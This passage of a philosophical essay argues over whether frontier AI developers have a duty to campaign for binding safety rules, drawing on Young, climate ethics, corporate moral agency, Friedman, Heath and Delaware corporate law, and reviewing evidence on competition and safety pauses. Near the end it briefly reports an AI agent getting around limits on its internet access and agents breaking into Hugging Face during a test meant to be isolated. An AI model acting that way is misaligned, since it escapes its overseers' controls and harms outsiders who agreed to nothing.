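In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2006) argues that duties of justice arise from social processes that connect people, often across borders, so people can have these duties even toward those who do not share their political institutions. She holds that institutions are needed because these connections already exist. Her argument covers individuals and institutional agents, including companies.

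Young's main example is the clothing industry. A shopper buys a shirt from a brand, which buys from a contractor, which runs a factory with dangerous conditions and very low pay. The factory owner may be guilty of a specific wrong, and a court or a critic can hold him liable for it. The shopper has broken no accepted rule, but purchases like hers, together with the ordinary decisions of brands and contractors, keep the workers in danger of domination and deprivation. Young calls this structural injustice. In her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the injustice shares a responsibility to work with others to change the process that produces it. This responsibility is forward-looking, so a person can have it without being guilty of anything.

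Young names four considerations that help people to judge how much they should do, and each bears on a developer:

- **Power** is influence over the process. A frontier developer has far more of it than a customer who pays for a chatbot.
- **Privilege** is benefit from the process. Developers that earn large revenues from rapid releases have more reason to act, and can usually better afford to.
- **Interest** is what an agent stands to gain from change. In the original race both developers would gain from a binding rule, and outsiders would gain much more. Young counts people who suffer an injustice among those responsible for ending it, so the public has a share too.
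- **Collective ability** is access to organizations that can act together. Developers have policy staff and contacts in government, which most of the people they may endanger do not.

"Connection" is the hardest part of the social connection model to make precise. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) calls the model intuitively appealing and tries to clarify what the word means. A pension fund that owns a chipmaker's shares, a programmer who uses an AI assistant and a university that trains engineers all contribute to competition in AI. If all of them are responsible, it is hard to tell whether any one of them has done its part.

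The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a different objection in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She argued that someone who has a responsibility to act and does nothing for years is to blame. Young avoided blame because she thought it made people defensive and divided those who needed to work together. Nussbaum seems right about a large company with an obvious opportunity to act. A developer's responsibility to seek a rule would mean almost nothing if we refused to criticize the developer for a decade of silence.

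Young's model may fit a developer's customers and investors better than the developer itself, because Young designed it for harms in which nobody can single out one participant's contribution. There are few frontier developers, and people can identify the AI systems that each one trains. If a developer releases a dangerous system, ordinary liability may apply to that developer directly. Young's model is more useful for explaining why a company that has done nothing wrong by ordinary standards still has to help change the terms of competition, including terms that extend beyond its own country. McKeown, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, develops Young's argument into a responsibility to take part in global civil society.

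### Climate ethics on acting alone and acting together

Writers on climate change face a problem that resembles the race between AI developers. Many people emit greenhouse gases, no one person's restraint makes much difference, and governments have not done enough. These writers ask whether each person must cut emissions even if others don't, or must do something else.

Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, argues that people who share a resource, such as a pasture, without a coordinated plan are obliged to support a collective agreement that reduces everyone's use. Many people believe that each user must also cut back to a level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. Johnson disagrees, because there is no reasonable expectation that voluntary restraint by individuals will save the pasture. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion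 in "It's Not My Fault" (2005). He tests a series of moral principles and finds none that shows it is wrong to take a gas-guzzling car for a Sunday drive just for fun. He thinks people should put their effort into getting governments to act.

Elizabeth Cripps distinguishes three duties that someone might have while collective action is missing. A mimicking duty is to do what a fair scheme would assign, such as cutting one's own emissions. A direct duty is to help victims or reduce the harm oneself. A promotional duty is to help bring about collective action. She gives priority to promotional duties and rejects arguments that cutting one's own carbon footprint should come first. She argues that people who together cause serious harm, and could together stop it, share a duty to organize even before they are an organized group, and that each person's main duty to promote collective action follows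 from this shared one.

A developer is mimicking when it tests its own models as thoroughly as a good law would require. It is taking direct action when it pays to protect hospitals against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and it is engaging in promotion when it asks a legislature to pass a law that binds every developer.

The argument for ranking promotion above mimicking is weaker for developers than for drivers, because there are so few developers. Suppose one of the two is careful while the other races. If a single careless company is almost as dangerous as two, outsiders might lose 9 instead of the 10 they lose when both race. The careful developer's payoff then falls from 2 to 1 to spare outsiders 1. If the danger is halfway between that 10 and the 1 they lose when both are careful, outsiders lose 5.5, so the same sacrifice spares them 4.5 and is hardly fruitless. The careful company might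 also fall behind and lose its influence to a reckless one, in which case acting alone might make outsiders worse off.

Promoting an institution can be worthwhile even when the effort will probably fail. Suppose that two developers will race unless a law binds them both, and that campaigning lowers one developer's payoff by 0.2 units but raises the chance of the law by 10 percentage points. The campaign reduces outsiders' expected loss by 0.9 units. The developer recovers half of its 0.2 units on average, because the campaign adds 10 percentage points to its chance of gaining 1 unit. A developer could have reason both to campaign and to be careful on its own.

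A standard reply to arguments from futility is that one citizen's letter to a politician rarely changes climate policy either. If making no difference excuses the Sunday drive, it seems to excuse not writing the letter. Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong need to explain why tiny contributions to politics count when tiny reductions in emissions do not. A frontier developer can't make much use of this reply, since legislators are likely to notice what the developer supports and opposes.

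A more serious difficulty is that a company could use the duty to promote institutions as an excuse, by lobbying for limits, losing, and then racing in the belief that it had done its duty. Giving promotion priority does not permit this, because the company still has a duty not to harm people whom its own conduct endangers. Restraint may also make its lobbying more effective, since legislators may doubt that a rule is workable if the company asking for it has never tried to follow it.

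Johnson's example also differs from the race because people who overgraze a pasture ruin it for themselves, whereas outsiders may bear most of the harm from the race. If racing suits both developers, they have no shared resource to save, and Johnson's obligation has to rest on the good of the wider public. In *The Tragedy of the Commons as an essentially aggregative harm*, Kahn (2014) bases a similar obligation on the duty to take reasonable precautions against causing harm. She argues that when many people's actions combine to cause harm, this duty requires those who would otherwise contribute to try to set up a collective solution. Business ethicists make a related argument about companies and the harms of their industries.

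Simon Caney's "Two Kinds of Climate Justice" (2014) separates first-order responsibilities, such as cutting emissions, from second-order responsibilities to make sure that others carry out theirs. Agents can do this by enforcing rules, changing incentives or making compliance easier, and the responsibility falls on those with the power to do so. For an AI developer, being careful is a first-order responsibility and getting its rivals to be careful is a second-order one. Because second-order responsibility depends more on power than on contribution to the problem, a cloud company that trains no frontier models but supplies companies that do might have a heavier one than a small developer. Telling the most powerful companies that their power gives them a special duty to influence the law is uncomfortable, since they could use that influence for their own benefit.

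### Rules that bind an unwilling rival

Where there is no civil condition, Kant would plainly let one developer press for a binding rule that another does not want, since he allows people to force others into a civil condition. Inside an existing state, the first developer may argue for the rule in public, and the legislature may impose it on both. Buchanan reaches the same result if basic human rights are at stake, but he adds conditions on the government. It must do a credible job of protecting those rights, respect them in doing so, and not have seized power from a legitimate government. It must also have democratic authorization where that is possible. Buchanan warns that a good reason for coercion does not entitle just anyone to use it, so the first developer could not, for example, sabotage its rival's training runs.

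Johnson's position is less clear, because he speaks of an agreement. If the agreement needs everyone's consent, an unwilling developer can veto it, and the obligation has no effect where a rule is most needed. If a majority may bind the rest, Johnson has to explain its authority, which the tragedy of the commons does not do by itself. He could borrow an explanation from Kant or Buchanan. Caney has less need to, since second-order responsibilities are meant to make others comply. Young leaves the method to those who share the responsibility. They may persuade, protest or campaign for a law, but sharing a responsibility does not by itself show that anyone may enforce it.

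The rival's complaint also depends on what the law would make it do. A law that forced it to campaign for AI regulation would interfere with its political freedom, but a requirement to test its models before release would only stop it from exposing people to a danger they had not accepted. Even on Nozick's view, a rival could have no right to race. He denied that third parties must restrain an attacker, but he argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may prohibit some risky activities if they compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages.

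The five arguments, including Rawls's, compare as follows.

| Argument | What brings the duty about | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Just arrangements are missing, and people can help to establish them | Lapses if the cost is too great; other duties may outweigh it |
| Kant | People cannot avoid affecting one another and have no common judge | No cost condition, and people may force others to join; much weaker inside an existing state |
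| Buchanan | Some people lack institutions that protect their basic human rights | A duty of justice that a legitimate government may enforce; lapses if the cost is excessive |
| Young | An agent contributes to structural injustice | Shared with others; grows with power, privilege, interest and collective ability |
| Climate ethics | A harm needs collective action, and an agent contributes to it or, for Caney, has power over those who do | For Johnson and Cripps, comes before restraint on one's own; Caney includes making others comply |

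## Deciding whether a company can have this duty

Rawls says that natural duties hold between people as equal moral persons, and a company is not obviously a moral person. Young includes companies in her account of responsibility, but Rawls, Kant and Buchanan wrote mainly about human beings and states. Extending the duties they describe to Anthropic or OpenAI requires a further argument.

In an early article, "Justice as Fairness" (1958), Rawls used the word "person" more loosely, allowing it to cover nations, business firms, churches and teams as well as human individuals, though he gave the individuals a certain logical priority. He was discussing principles for shared practices, not the natural duty of justice, so the remark shows only that he did not find it absurd to treat a firm as a party with claims and duties.

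The original position provides a better argument. The parties can decide whether they would want companies to have the duty without imagining that they might turn out to be companies themselves. Some of them may turn out to own shares in a powerful company, and many more will live with the effects of what such companies do. The parties have little reason to let people escape the duty by incorporating, since those best able to help build missing institutions would be the first to do so. But they would gain nothing by giving a duty to something that could not act on it, so the argument works only if companies can be moral agents.

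### What a corporate moral agent is

A moral agent can act on moral reasons, and others can properly hold it responsible for what it does. An adult human is a moral agent, unlike a flood. A company could be a moral agent without having a human's rights. For example, someone can blame a company for an oil spill without thinking that closing the company would be murder.

The philosopher Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that a company can be a moral agent. He pointed out that a company has an internal decision structure, with a chart of who decides what and rules for when a decision counts as the company's own. When a board follows those rules, the company acts on reasons that may differ from any director's private reasons.

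Philip Pettit's "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007) gives three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to act on its judgment. A developer deciding whether to support a safety bill seems to meet all three. The bill affects other people's safety, the developer has test results and policy staff to judge it with, and its board can direct what it does. A skeptic will say that the judgment belongs to the directors and that "the company" is only shorthand for them. Pettit answers with a puzzle about voting. Suppose a board's policy is to campaign for a law if it would make the public safer and the company can afford the campaign.

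| Director | Would the law make the public safer? | Can the company afford the campaign? | Should the company campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote only on the last question, they reject the campaign by two to one, even though, for each of the policy's two conditions, a majority thinks it holds. They can keep the company consistent by voting on the two conditions instead and applying the policy to the results. The company then campaigns, although two of its three directors would have decided against it. Its position on the campaign is therefore not just the sum of theirs. Pettit concludes that a group which keeps its judgments consistent in this way is an agent distinct from its members.

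Manuel Velasquez argued in "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do" (1983) that an agent is morally responsible for an act only if it both forms the intention and carries out the act with its own body. A company has no body and acts only through human beings, so on his view it is never morally responsible. Velasquez also worried that blaming a company lets the guilty people inside it hide. Amy Sepinwall has argued that blame makes sense only for something that can feel guilt, which a company cannot. A common view in management and finance is that a company is a legal fiction that serves its investors.

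These objections are stronger against blaming companies than against giving them duties. Someone who orders an employee to dump waste is responsible for the dumping, so acting through other people does not rule out responsibility. Feeling guilt may matter to whether a company deserves to suffer for what it did, but a company can follow a requirement without feeling anything. It can keep a contract after everyone who signed it has left and change its testing policy when the evidence changes, which is enough for a duty to guide it.

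### Hsieh and Wettstein on promoting just institutions

The business ethicist Nien-hê Hsieh has asked almost the same question about multinational companies. He starts from *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where Rawls extends his theory to relations between societies and argues that well-ordered peoples must assist societies whose circumstances keep them from having just or decent institutions. This duty ends once those societies can manage their own affairs. In *The Obligations of Transnational Corporations* (2004), Hsieh argues that companies from rich countries operating in poor ones sometimes have a limited version of this duty, though people normally assign it to governments.

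Hsieh goes further in a later article, *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?* (2009), arguing that multinationals must promote well-ordered institutions in host countries that lack them. He bases this on the negative duty not to cause harm, though promoting institutions is a positive act. A mining company shows how that duty could lead to such an act. If a country has no working courts or environmental inspectors, the company's waste may poison a river and nobody will make it stop or pay. Inspectors would make the harm less likely, and courts would make it easier to repair. A company that wants to keep mining there without harming people therefore has a reason to help set them up.

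The weak point in Hsieh's argument is that the company could also leave the country. A duty not to harm requires it either to make its operations safe or to end them, and once it ends them, the duty gives it no reason to improve the country's courts. Florian Wettstein accepts Hsieh's conclusion but thinks the negative duty cannot support it alone. In *For Better or For Worse* (2010), he bases the duty to promote just institutions on positive obligation instead. He borrows the idea of "private political authority" from Stephen Kobrin, who used it for the power companies have gained in matters once left to governments. Wettstein argues that political authority brings political responsibility, which involves more than avoiding harm.

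Unlike the mining company, a frontier developer makes a product that can endanger people far from where it operates, and a rival may be creating the same danger. In the version of the earlier race where one developer's restraint spares outsiders 4.5 units of harm, the negative duty covers those units because the harm would come from the developer's own conduct. A law that makes both developers careful spares outsiders another 4.5 units, which would come from the rival's conduct. A developer normally owes outsiders help with this second harm only if it has a positive duty to protect people from others.

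There is an exception if the rival races only because the developer does. In an assurance problem, the rival would be careful if it expected the developer to be careful too, so a developer that races helps cause the rival to race. The negative duty could then also cover part of the second 4.5, though the rival still made its own choice. In an isolation problem, the rival would have raced anyway, so the exception doesn't apply.

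Hsieh's version best fits a developer that is still racing its rivals. Such a developer is exposing people to danger, which it can reduce by holding back or by helping to establish a rule. If it says it cannot hold back alone because a rival would overtake it, it has more reason to work for the rule. This argument needs no controversial premise about helping strangers. But a developer that is already careful has done most of what the negative duty requires.

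Wettstein's version is needed to cover that careful developer and the danger that rivals create. His point about authority also fits AI developers well. A company that decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release is deciding how much danger the public must accept, which is normally a government's job. If the company should not have that authority, it can give some of it up by asking for binding public rules.

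Other writers divide the duties differently. Cornelissen (2021) holds that a multinational's first duty is not to take part in unjust and coercive institutions, but adds positive duties to redress wrongs and work toward just institutions, depending on the company's nature and capacities. Bilchitz (2026), in *Beyond a Corporate Responsibility to Respect?*, goes further, arguing that companies have positive obligations to fulfill fundamental rights. Defenders of purely negative duties appeal to autonomy, but Bilchitz replies that autonomy itself has preconditions, such as resources. A company might accept Cornelissen's limited positive duties while rejecting Bilchitz's broader ones.

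Hsieh also has to answer the objection that a foreign company interferes in another country's affairs when it promotes institutions there. An American developer that lobbies Congress is in a better position because Congress already governs it, though corporate political power raises democratic objections at home too.

### Friedman on spending the owners' money

The economist Milton Friedman rejected this approach in "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits" (1970). He wrote that only people have responsibilities, and that a manager's responsibility is to the owners who employ him. The owners usually want as much profit as possible within society's basic legal and customary rules. Friedman argued that a manager who spends company money on a social cause is in effect taxing the owners, customers or employees and deciding how to spend the tax, though nobody elected him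 to do so. The owners could have given the money away themselves. According to Rauterberg (2016), corporate law tends toward a similar view, while most business ethicists want managers to balance the interests of everyone the company affects.

Friedman's manager could still lobby for a rule if the company expected to gain more from it than the lobbying cost. The campaign in the earlier example fails that test, because the developer recovers on average only half of the 0.2 units it spends. Friedman's manager would have reason to pay for the campaign only if it raised the chance of the law by more than 20 percentage points, instead of 10.

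The objection about unelected managers is less serious for lobbying than for other good works. Friedman's example was a manager who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interests justify. That manager makes a public decision alone, whereas a manager who asks Congress for a rule leaves the decision to elected officials. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman also accepted that "neighborhood effects", his term for costs that fall on third parties, can justify government action. He would therefore have to object to the cost to the owners rather than to the rule itself.

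That objection fails if the company is endangering people. Owners cannot authorize a manager to do what they had no right to do themselves. If they may not expose strangers to a serious danger for profit, they cannot complain when the manager spends some of their money to reduce it. *Responsibilities and Role of Business in Relation to Society* similarly starts from the ordinary duty not to harm, which it treats as an adequate basis for managers' responsibilities. Friedman's case is much stronger where the developer's own conduct is safe and the campaign would only protect people from rival developers.

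### Singer and Berkey on companies and the basic structure

Abraham Singer (2015) bases his objection on Rawls's own theory. In *There Is No Rawlsian Theory of Corporate Governance*, he argues that the corporation is not part of the basic structure of society, so Rawls's principles of justice don't apply to it. He considers the theory's inability to address corporations a weakness, whatever one thinks of them, and does not mean his argument as a defense of companies.

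The dispute is partly about what counts as coercive. *Are Rawlsian Considerations of Corporate Governance Illiberal?* (2016) presents the argument that the basic structure consists of legally coercive structures, and that corporate governance falls outside it because employees can leave a company. The article replies that being able to leave does not settle the matter. It matters even less for outsiders whom an AI system might injure, since they never joined the company.

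But a company doesn't have to be part of the basic structure to have the natural duty of justice. Rawls gives the duty to citizens, who aren't part of it either. Singer's argument is about whether principles designed for a whole society should govern the inside of a company, such as how it chooses its board. A developer that asks for a testing law is trying to change the rules companies operate under, and those rules are much more plausibly part of the basic structure. In *Rawls Well That Ends Well*, a reply to his critics, Singer himself offers two ways to use Rawls in business ethics without applying the principles of justice to the corporation.

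Brian Berkey (2021), in *Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics*, denies that principles of justice bind companies only if, or only insofar as, they are part of the basic structure. He argues that we should be concerned with how companies' conduct affects people's economic and social conditions, and a company can have such effects however philosophers define the basic structure. His conclusion is close to Cohen's and Murphy's view that the same principles apply to institutions and individuals. It would mean that principles of justice apply to a developer's own conduct as well as to its lobbying.

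One objection to Berkey is that society works better if governments and companies have different jobs. Smith (2018), in *Navigating Our Way Between Market and State*, traces many disputes about corporate responsibility to disagreements over this division of moral labor. But even if the division is strict, somebody has to help the government when it lacks the law it needs to do its job.

### Heath's rules for competing firms

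The philosopher Joseph Heath's market failures approach begins with the reason society lets companies seek profit. As Blunden (2021) explains in *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures*, competition pushes prices toward the level where supply meets demand, which lets people make more Pareto improvements, or exchanges that benefit someone and leave nobody worse off. A market failure is a condition that interferes with this process, such as pollution that no price reflects or a seller hiding a defect. A company that profits from market failures undermines the reason for letting it pursue profit.

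Heath derives ten rules from this. For example, companies should minimize harm to outsiders and should not erect barriers that keep competitors out. The seventh rule is "Do not oppose regulation aimed at correcting market imperfections." A review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, Heath's 2014 book setting out the rules, also states this rule as a prohibition, saying that a good sport in business refuses to lobby against such regulation. A developer that paid for advertisements against a well-designed testing law would break the rule, but one that said nothing about the law for ten years would not, though it might break Rawls's duty to help create just institutions.

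Heath asks more of a company that breaks his other rules. If one company stops exploiting a market failure and its rivals do not, they may drive it out of business. Blunden reports that Heath and Singer both regard this risk as at best an excuse for continuing, and that a company may use it only while trying to bring its rivals into compliance, for instance by supporting regulation. A developer that races because its rivals race must therefore actively try to bring them into compliance. Heath's argument does not rely on the original position or on any duty to help strangers.

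The approach has a problem when a rule would make developers worse off. A binding law is a Pareto improvement in the original race, but if mutual racing gave each developer a payoff of 3.5, the law would leave each of them 0.5 worse off. Outsiders, who gain 9, could in principle transfer 1 in total to the developers and still be 8 better off. Economists call such a change Kaldor-Hicks efficient. Jeffrey Moriarty objects that Heath claims to rely on the Pareto standard but needs the Kaldor-Hicks one, since ending a monopoly also hurts the monopolist. Blunden answers that correcting market failures generally lets prices work properly and so allows more Pareto improvements across the economy, even if the monopolist loses.

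Heath's appeal to efficiency suits monopolies better than dangerous AI systems, because people have a reason not to kill one another whether or not refraining increases the number of beneficial exchanges. Endörfer and Larue argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath's approach fails to rule out significant harms even under perfect competition. His ten rules are therefore better treated as a minimum, and a developer that follows them all may still owe something to the people it endangers.

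Singer would also give companies duties to address "justice failures", in which the state fails to achieve morally desirable forms of equality. His reason is partly that companies have so much power, including the power to lobby. But Blunden notes that Singer also forbids companies to bypass the democratic process by funding campaigns or lobbying for policies they prefer. A developer that accepts Singer's view therefore has to support corrective regulation without using its influence to get whatever law suits it best.

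### What corporate law allows

Even if a company can have the duty, its directors may say that the law forbids them from acting on it. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors of an ordinary company owe duties to the company and its stockholders. But under the business judgment rule, courts rarely overturn an informed decision that directors make in good faith and without a conflict of interest. A board could support an AI safety law because a disaster would damage the whole industry, or because clear rules would reassure customers.

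The law limits directors who give up on financial returns altogether. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court rejected a defensive share plan that the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, had justified partly by its community-service mission. An ordinary board that openly sacrificed its stockholders' interests to protect the public would take a legal risk. It could avoid that risk by finding a business reason but, as *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* reports, John Corvino objects to relying on such reasons because the argument that morality pays fails just when people most need a reason to be moral.

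Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Delaware's statute requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors may therefore support a law they expect to lower profits, provided they have weighed all three. The statute protects their decision if they are informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it.

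The same flexibility allows a board to balance the three interests and decide not to lobby. Under the statute, only stockholders can sue over that balance, and they must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. OpenAI's directors have less discretion in matters of safety and security. When the company adopted the form in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that they would consider only its mission in such matters, not stockholders' returns. It is unclear whether campaigning for a law counts as one of these matters.

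The public benefit corporation form removes excuses more than it creates duties. Directors cannot say that the law makes them put profit first. Friedman's complaint is also weaker when it comes from investors who bought shares after the company adopted its purpose, because they knew its directors might spend money on that purpose. The charter may even create an obligation in Rawls's narrow sense, since the company voluntarily committed itself. But a commitment to responsible development does not specify lobbying, so the reason to lobby must still come from one of the other arguments.

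### What falls to people if the company has no duty

Even if Velasquez is right that companies have no moral duties, the natural duty of justice would still apply to the people who run, own or work for a developer. Each of them has that duty as a person, and incorporating the company doesn't cancel it.

Rawls's cost condition then works differently, because it excuses people only from costs to themselves. A chief executive could not decline to support a law merely because the company would earn less, since that loss would fall mostly on the owners. Her reason to avoid it would come from her promises to them. Those promises cannot cancel a duty to third parties, but they limit what she may do with company money. She can still testify truthfully, put a proposal to the board and refuse to lead a campaign against a just rule.

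Directors can use authority that an executive may lack to approve the company's position on a bill, ask what its lobbyists are doing and dismiss an executive who undermines that position. Large investors can press the directors or vote against them, and in a public benefit corporation, investors whose holdings are above the legal threshold can sue. Someone who holds a few shares through a pension fund can do little except write to the fund's managers. Young's four considerations, especially power and collective ability, are a reasonable way to divide the work among these people.

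Dividing the duty among individuals leaves a gap, as the three directors' vote illustrates. The second director opposed the campaign because she thought it too expensive, and the third because he thought the law would not help. Both may have been careful and sincere, so neither has clearly failed in a duty. Yet the board's majority judgments committed the company to campaigning, and it did not campaign. If only individuals can have the duty, nobody is to blame for that. This is a good reason to treat the company as a duty-bearer as well, provided that blaming it does not excuse directors who acted badly.

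Employees have the least authority over a developer's policy, but they can act together, as in the July 2026 employee letter "Pacing the Frontier". An employee who speaks out alone may lose a promotion or a job, but a company would find it harder to punish many at once. If each employee would sign provided enough others did, they have their own assurance problem, which an organizer can reduce by collecting names privately before publishing any. Valentini's requirement that people show willingness when success is uncertain also supports signing.

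Signing the letter costs the company's owners almost nothing, so Friedman's complaint about spending other people's money hardly applies. How far signing fulfills a person's duty depends on what else that person could do. A junior engineer with no say in policy may have done a fair share by signing, but a vice president who signed and then approved money to defeat a just safety bill would not have. The company cannot claim the letter as its own contribution, because employees who sign for themselves do not commit it to anything. Its directors would have to adopt the letter's position and act on it. Amodei's later essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, does not by itself show that the letter persuaded anyone to do so.

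## Checking whether competition among AI developers calls for new public rules

A developer has a duty to help create just rules only if such rules are missing. To establish that they are, one has to show that competition makes developers less careful, that the extra danger is an injustice to the people who bear it, and that existing law does not already prevent this. If competition only wastes developers' money, or if courts can already keep them careful, a company may have commercial reasons to ask for regulation, but it has no duty of justice to do so.

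### Whether competition makes developers less careful

In November 2026, OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, but it has something to gain from saying so. A developer that releases a model too early looks better if it can blame its rivals, and one that wants a law its smaller competitors can't afford to follow has a reason to exaggerate the pressure it faces. The complaint is also too general to show which decisions competition changed.

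People who have left a developer have different interests. Toner and McCauley, in *Two former OpenAI board members say AI firms can’t be left to govern themselves* (2024), wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Both belonged to the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and both left when he returned, so they had no reason to make excuses for the company. But their claim is about profit incentives, which might lead even a monopolist to neglect safety.

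Companies' actions are better evidence, and the most discussed example is a promise that Anthropic withdrew. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company replaced a trigger for stopping with more flexible responses, and a board member wrote that it no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. Transformer's "The end of voluntary pauses" (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead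 over a competitor.

Anthropic's main justification was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME*, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A company facing the isolation problem would reason this way, but so would one that just wanted to drop an inconvenient promise. The withdrawal is still fairly good evidence of the isolation problem, because Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices. A company that benefits from such a reputation would probably not weaken its best-known safety promise unless it expected the promise to put it at a disadvantage.

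It is less clear that Anthropic ever promised to stop alone. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, readers argue over an earlier article about commitments of this kind. One notes that the article describes delaying development "if needed" and makes no explicit exception for a rival that keeps going, but also quotes its warning that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the board. If the pledge was always premised on others holding back too, removing it was a smaller change than the headlines suggested.

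Later in 2026, both companies did slow down. Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks in the summer. The Press Trust of India's "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" reported that OpenAI paused more of its work in September, after an agent, an AI system that acts on its own, got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI has since said that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was at least six weeks and that Amodei denied any security incident had prompted it. The company wanted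 time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to make its behavior more reliable. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were to follow.

These pauses refute the claim that competition makes caution impossible. The Tribune's *If powerful AI is used to impress worldview, results could be dystopian* reports that Altman had already rejected that claim in September, when he said that developers need not wait for legislation and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But a company that delays for six weeks might have delayed for six months if no competitor had been close behind. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than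 a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it.

Outsiders also have trouble checking a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one, and that the company's products kept arriving on schedule. The post still accepts that there was a delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in the filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The same filing warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. Lawyers list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning doesn't show how strong the competitive pressure is, but the company did describe caution as a competitive disadvantage when investors would not admire it for saying so.

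The withdrawn pledge and the later delay are consistent. Anthropic will pause when it judges a pause worthwhile, but won't promise in advance to pause regardless of what its rivals do. The public therefore gets as much caution as the company considers practical at the time. A law that applied to every developer would remove the reason Anthropic gave for refusing to bind itself.

Academic research is of limited help. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) studied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using corporate documents, public statements, journalism and academic work. He coded the material under five headings, including how much competitive pressure each company faced and whether its ethics staff could influence or delay a decision. All four companies had visible structures for ethical oversight, but he found that these were often only advisory and lost influence when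 pressure to release products grew. For example, he cites Google's dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and its later cuts to teams that worked on responsible innovation.

Frimpong acknowledges that he coded the documents alone and had no interviews or internal records. A larger problem is that he chose companies that faced strong competition and had documented disputes over ethics or governance, so every case included both the supposed cause and its effect. Without a company that faced little competition, he cannot tell whether competition weakened the ethics staff or whether large companies generally ignore them. He also found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated it as an example of the same risk. The study is useful evidence that an ethics department may have little power, but weak evidence that competition is the reason.

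Economic theory gives a reason to expect competition to matter when being first to market is valuable. Askell and colleagues note that testing, research into side effects and limits on a product all take time and money that a company may never recover through sales or avoided lawsuits. Customers might reward safer products, but they cannot easily judge how safe a complex AI model is. How much a delay hurts a company depends on how much it would gain by being first. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and knows better what customers and regulators want, and in some markets these advantages are greater than the leader's. Amodei evidently doesn't think AI is such a market, since he presents giving up part of Anthropic's commercial lead as a sacrifice.

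The evidence makes it likely that competition reduces developers' caution, but doesn't show by how much. A director can learn more about her own company by asking whether it ever shortened a test or moved a release date because of a rival's announcement, and whether anyone objected. If the company did either, she knows that competition has made at least one developer less careful.

### Whether the extra danger is an injustice

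Competition can leave people worse off without wronging them. If two airlines each spend heavily on advertising that cancels out the other's, both would profit from agreeing to spend less, but neither has suffered an injustice. The unit that each side loses when both race in the two-developer example is the same kind of waste. Harming other people isn't necessarily unjust either. A new bakery may ruin an old one across the street, but the old baker had no right to keep his customers.

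People do have a right not to be killed or injured, so endangering their lives is more serious than causing them lost business. But endangering someone's life isn't always unjust. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains this by suggesting that each person has a right not to face risks from others, but that this right gives way when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the person's own advantage. Driving comes close to meeting this condition, because pedestrians also ride in cars and buses, the law sets speed limits and requires insurance, and voters can replace lawmakers.

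Unregulated competition in AI has fewer of these features. People who use a model have at least accepted its terms of service, but others have agreed to nothing. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the previous month during what was supposed to be an isolated test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face had not volunteered for the test. The incident shows that a developer's internal decisions can harm outsiders before it releases anything, though it doesn't prove that competition was to blame.

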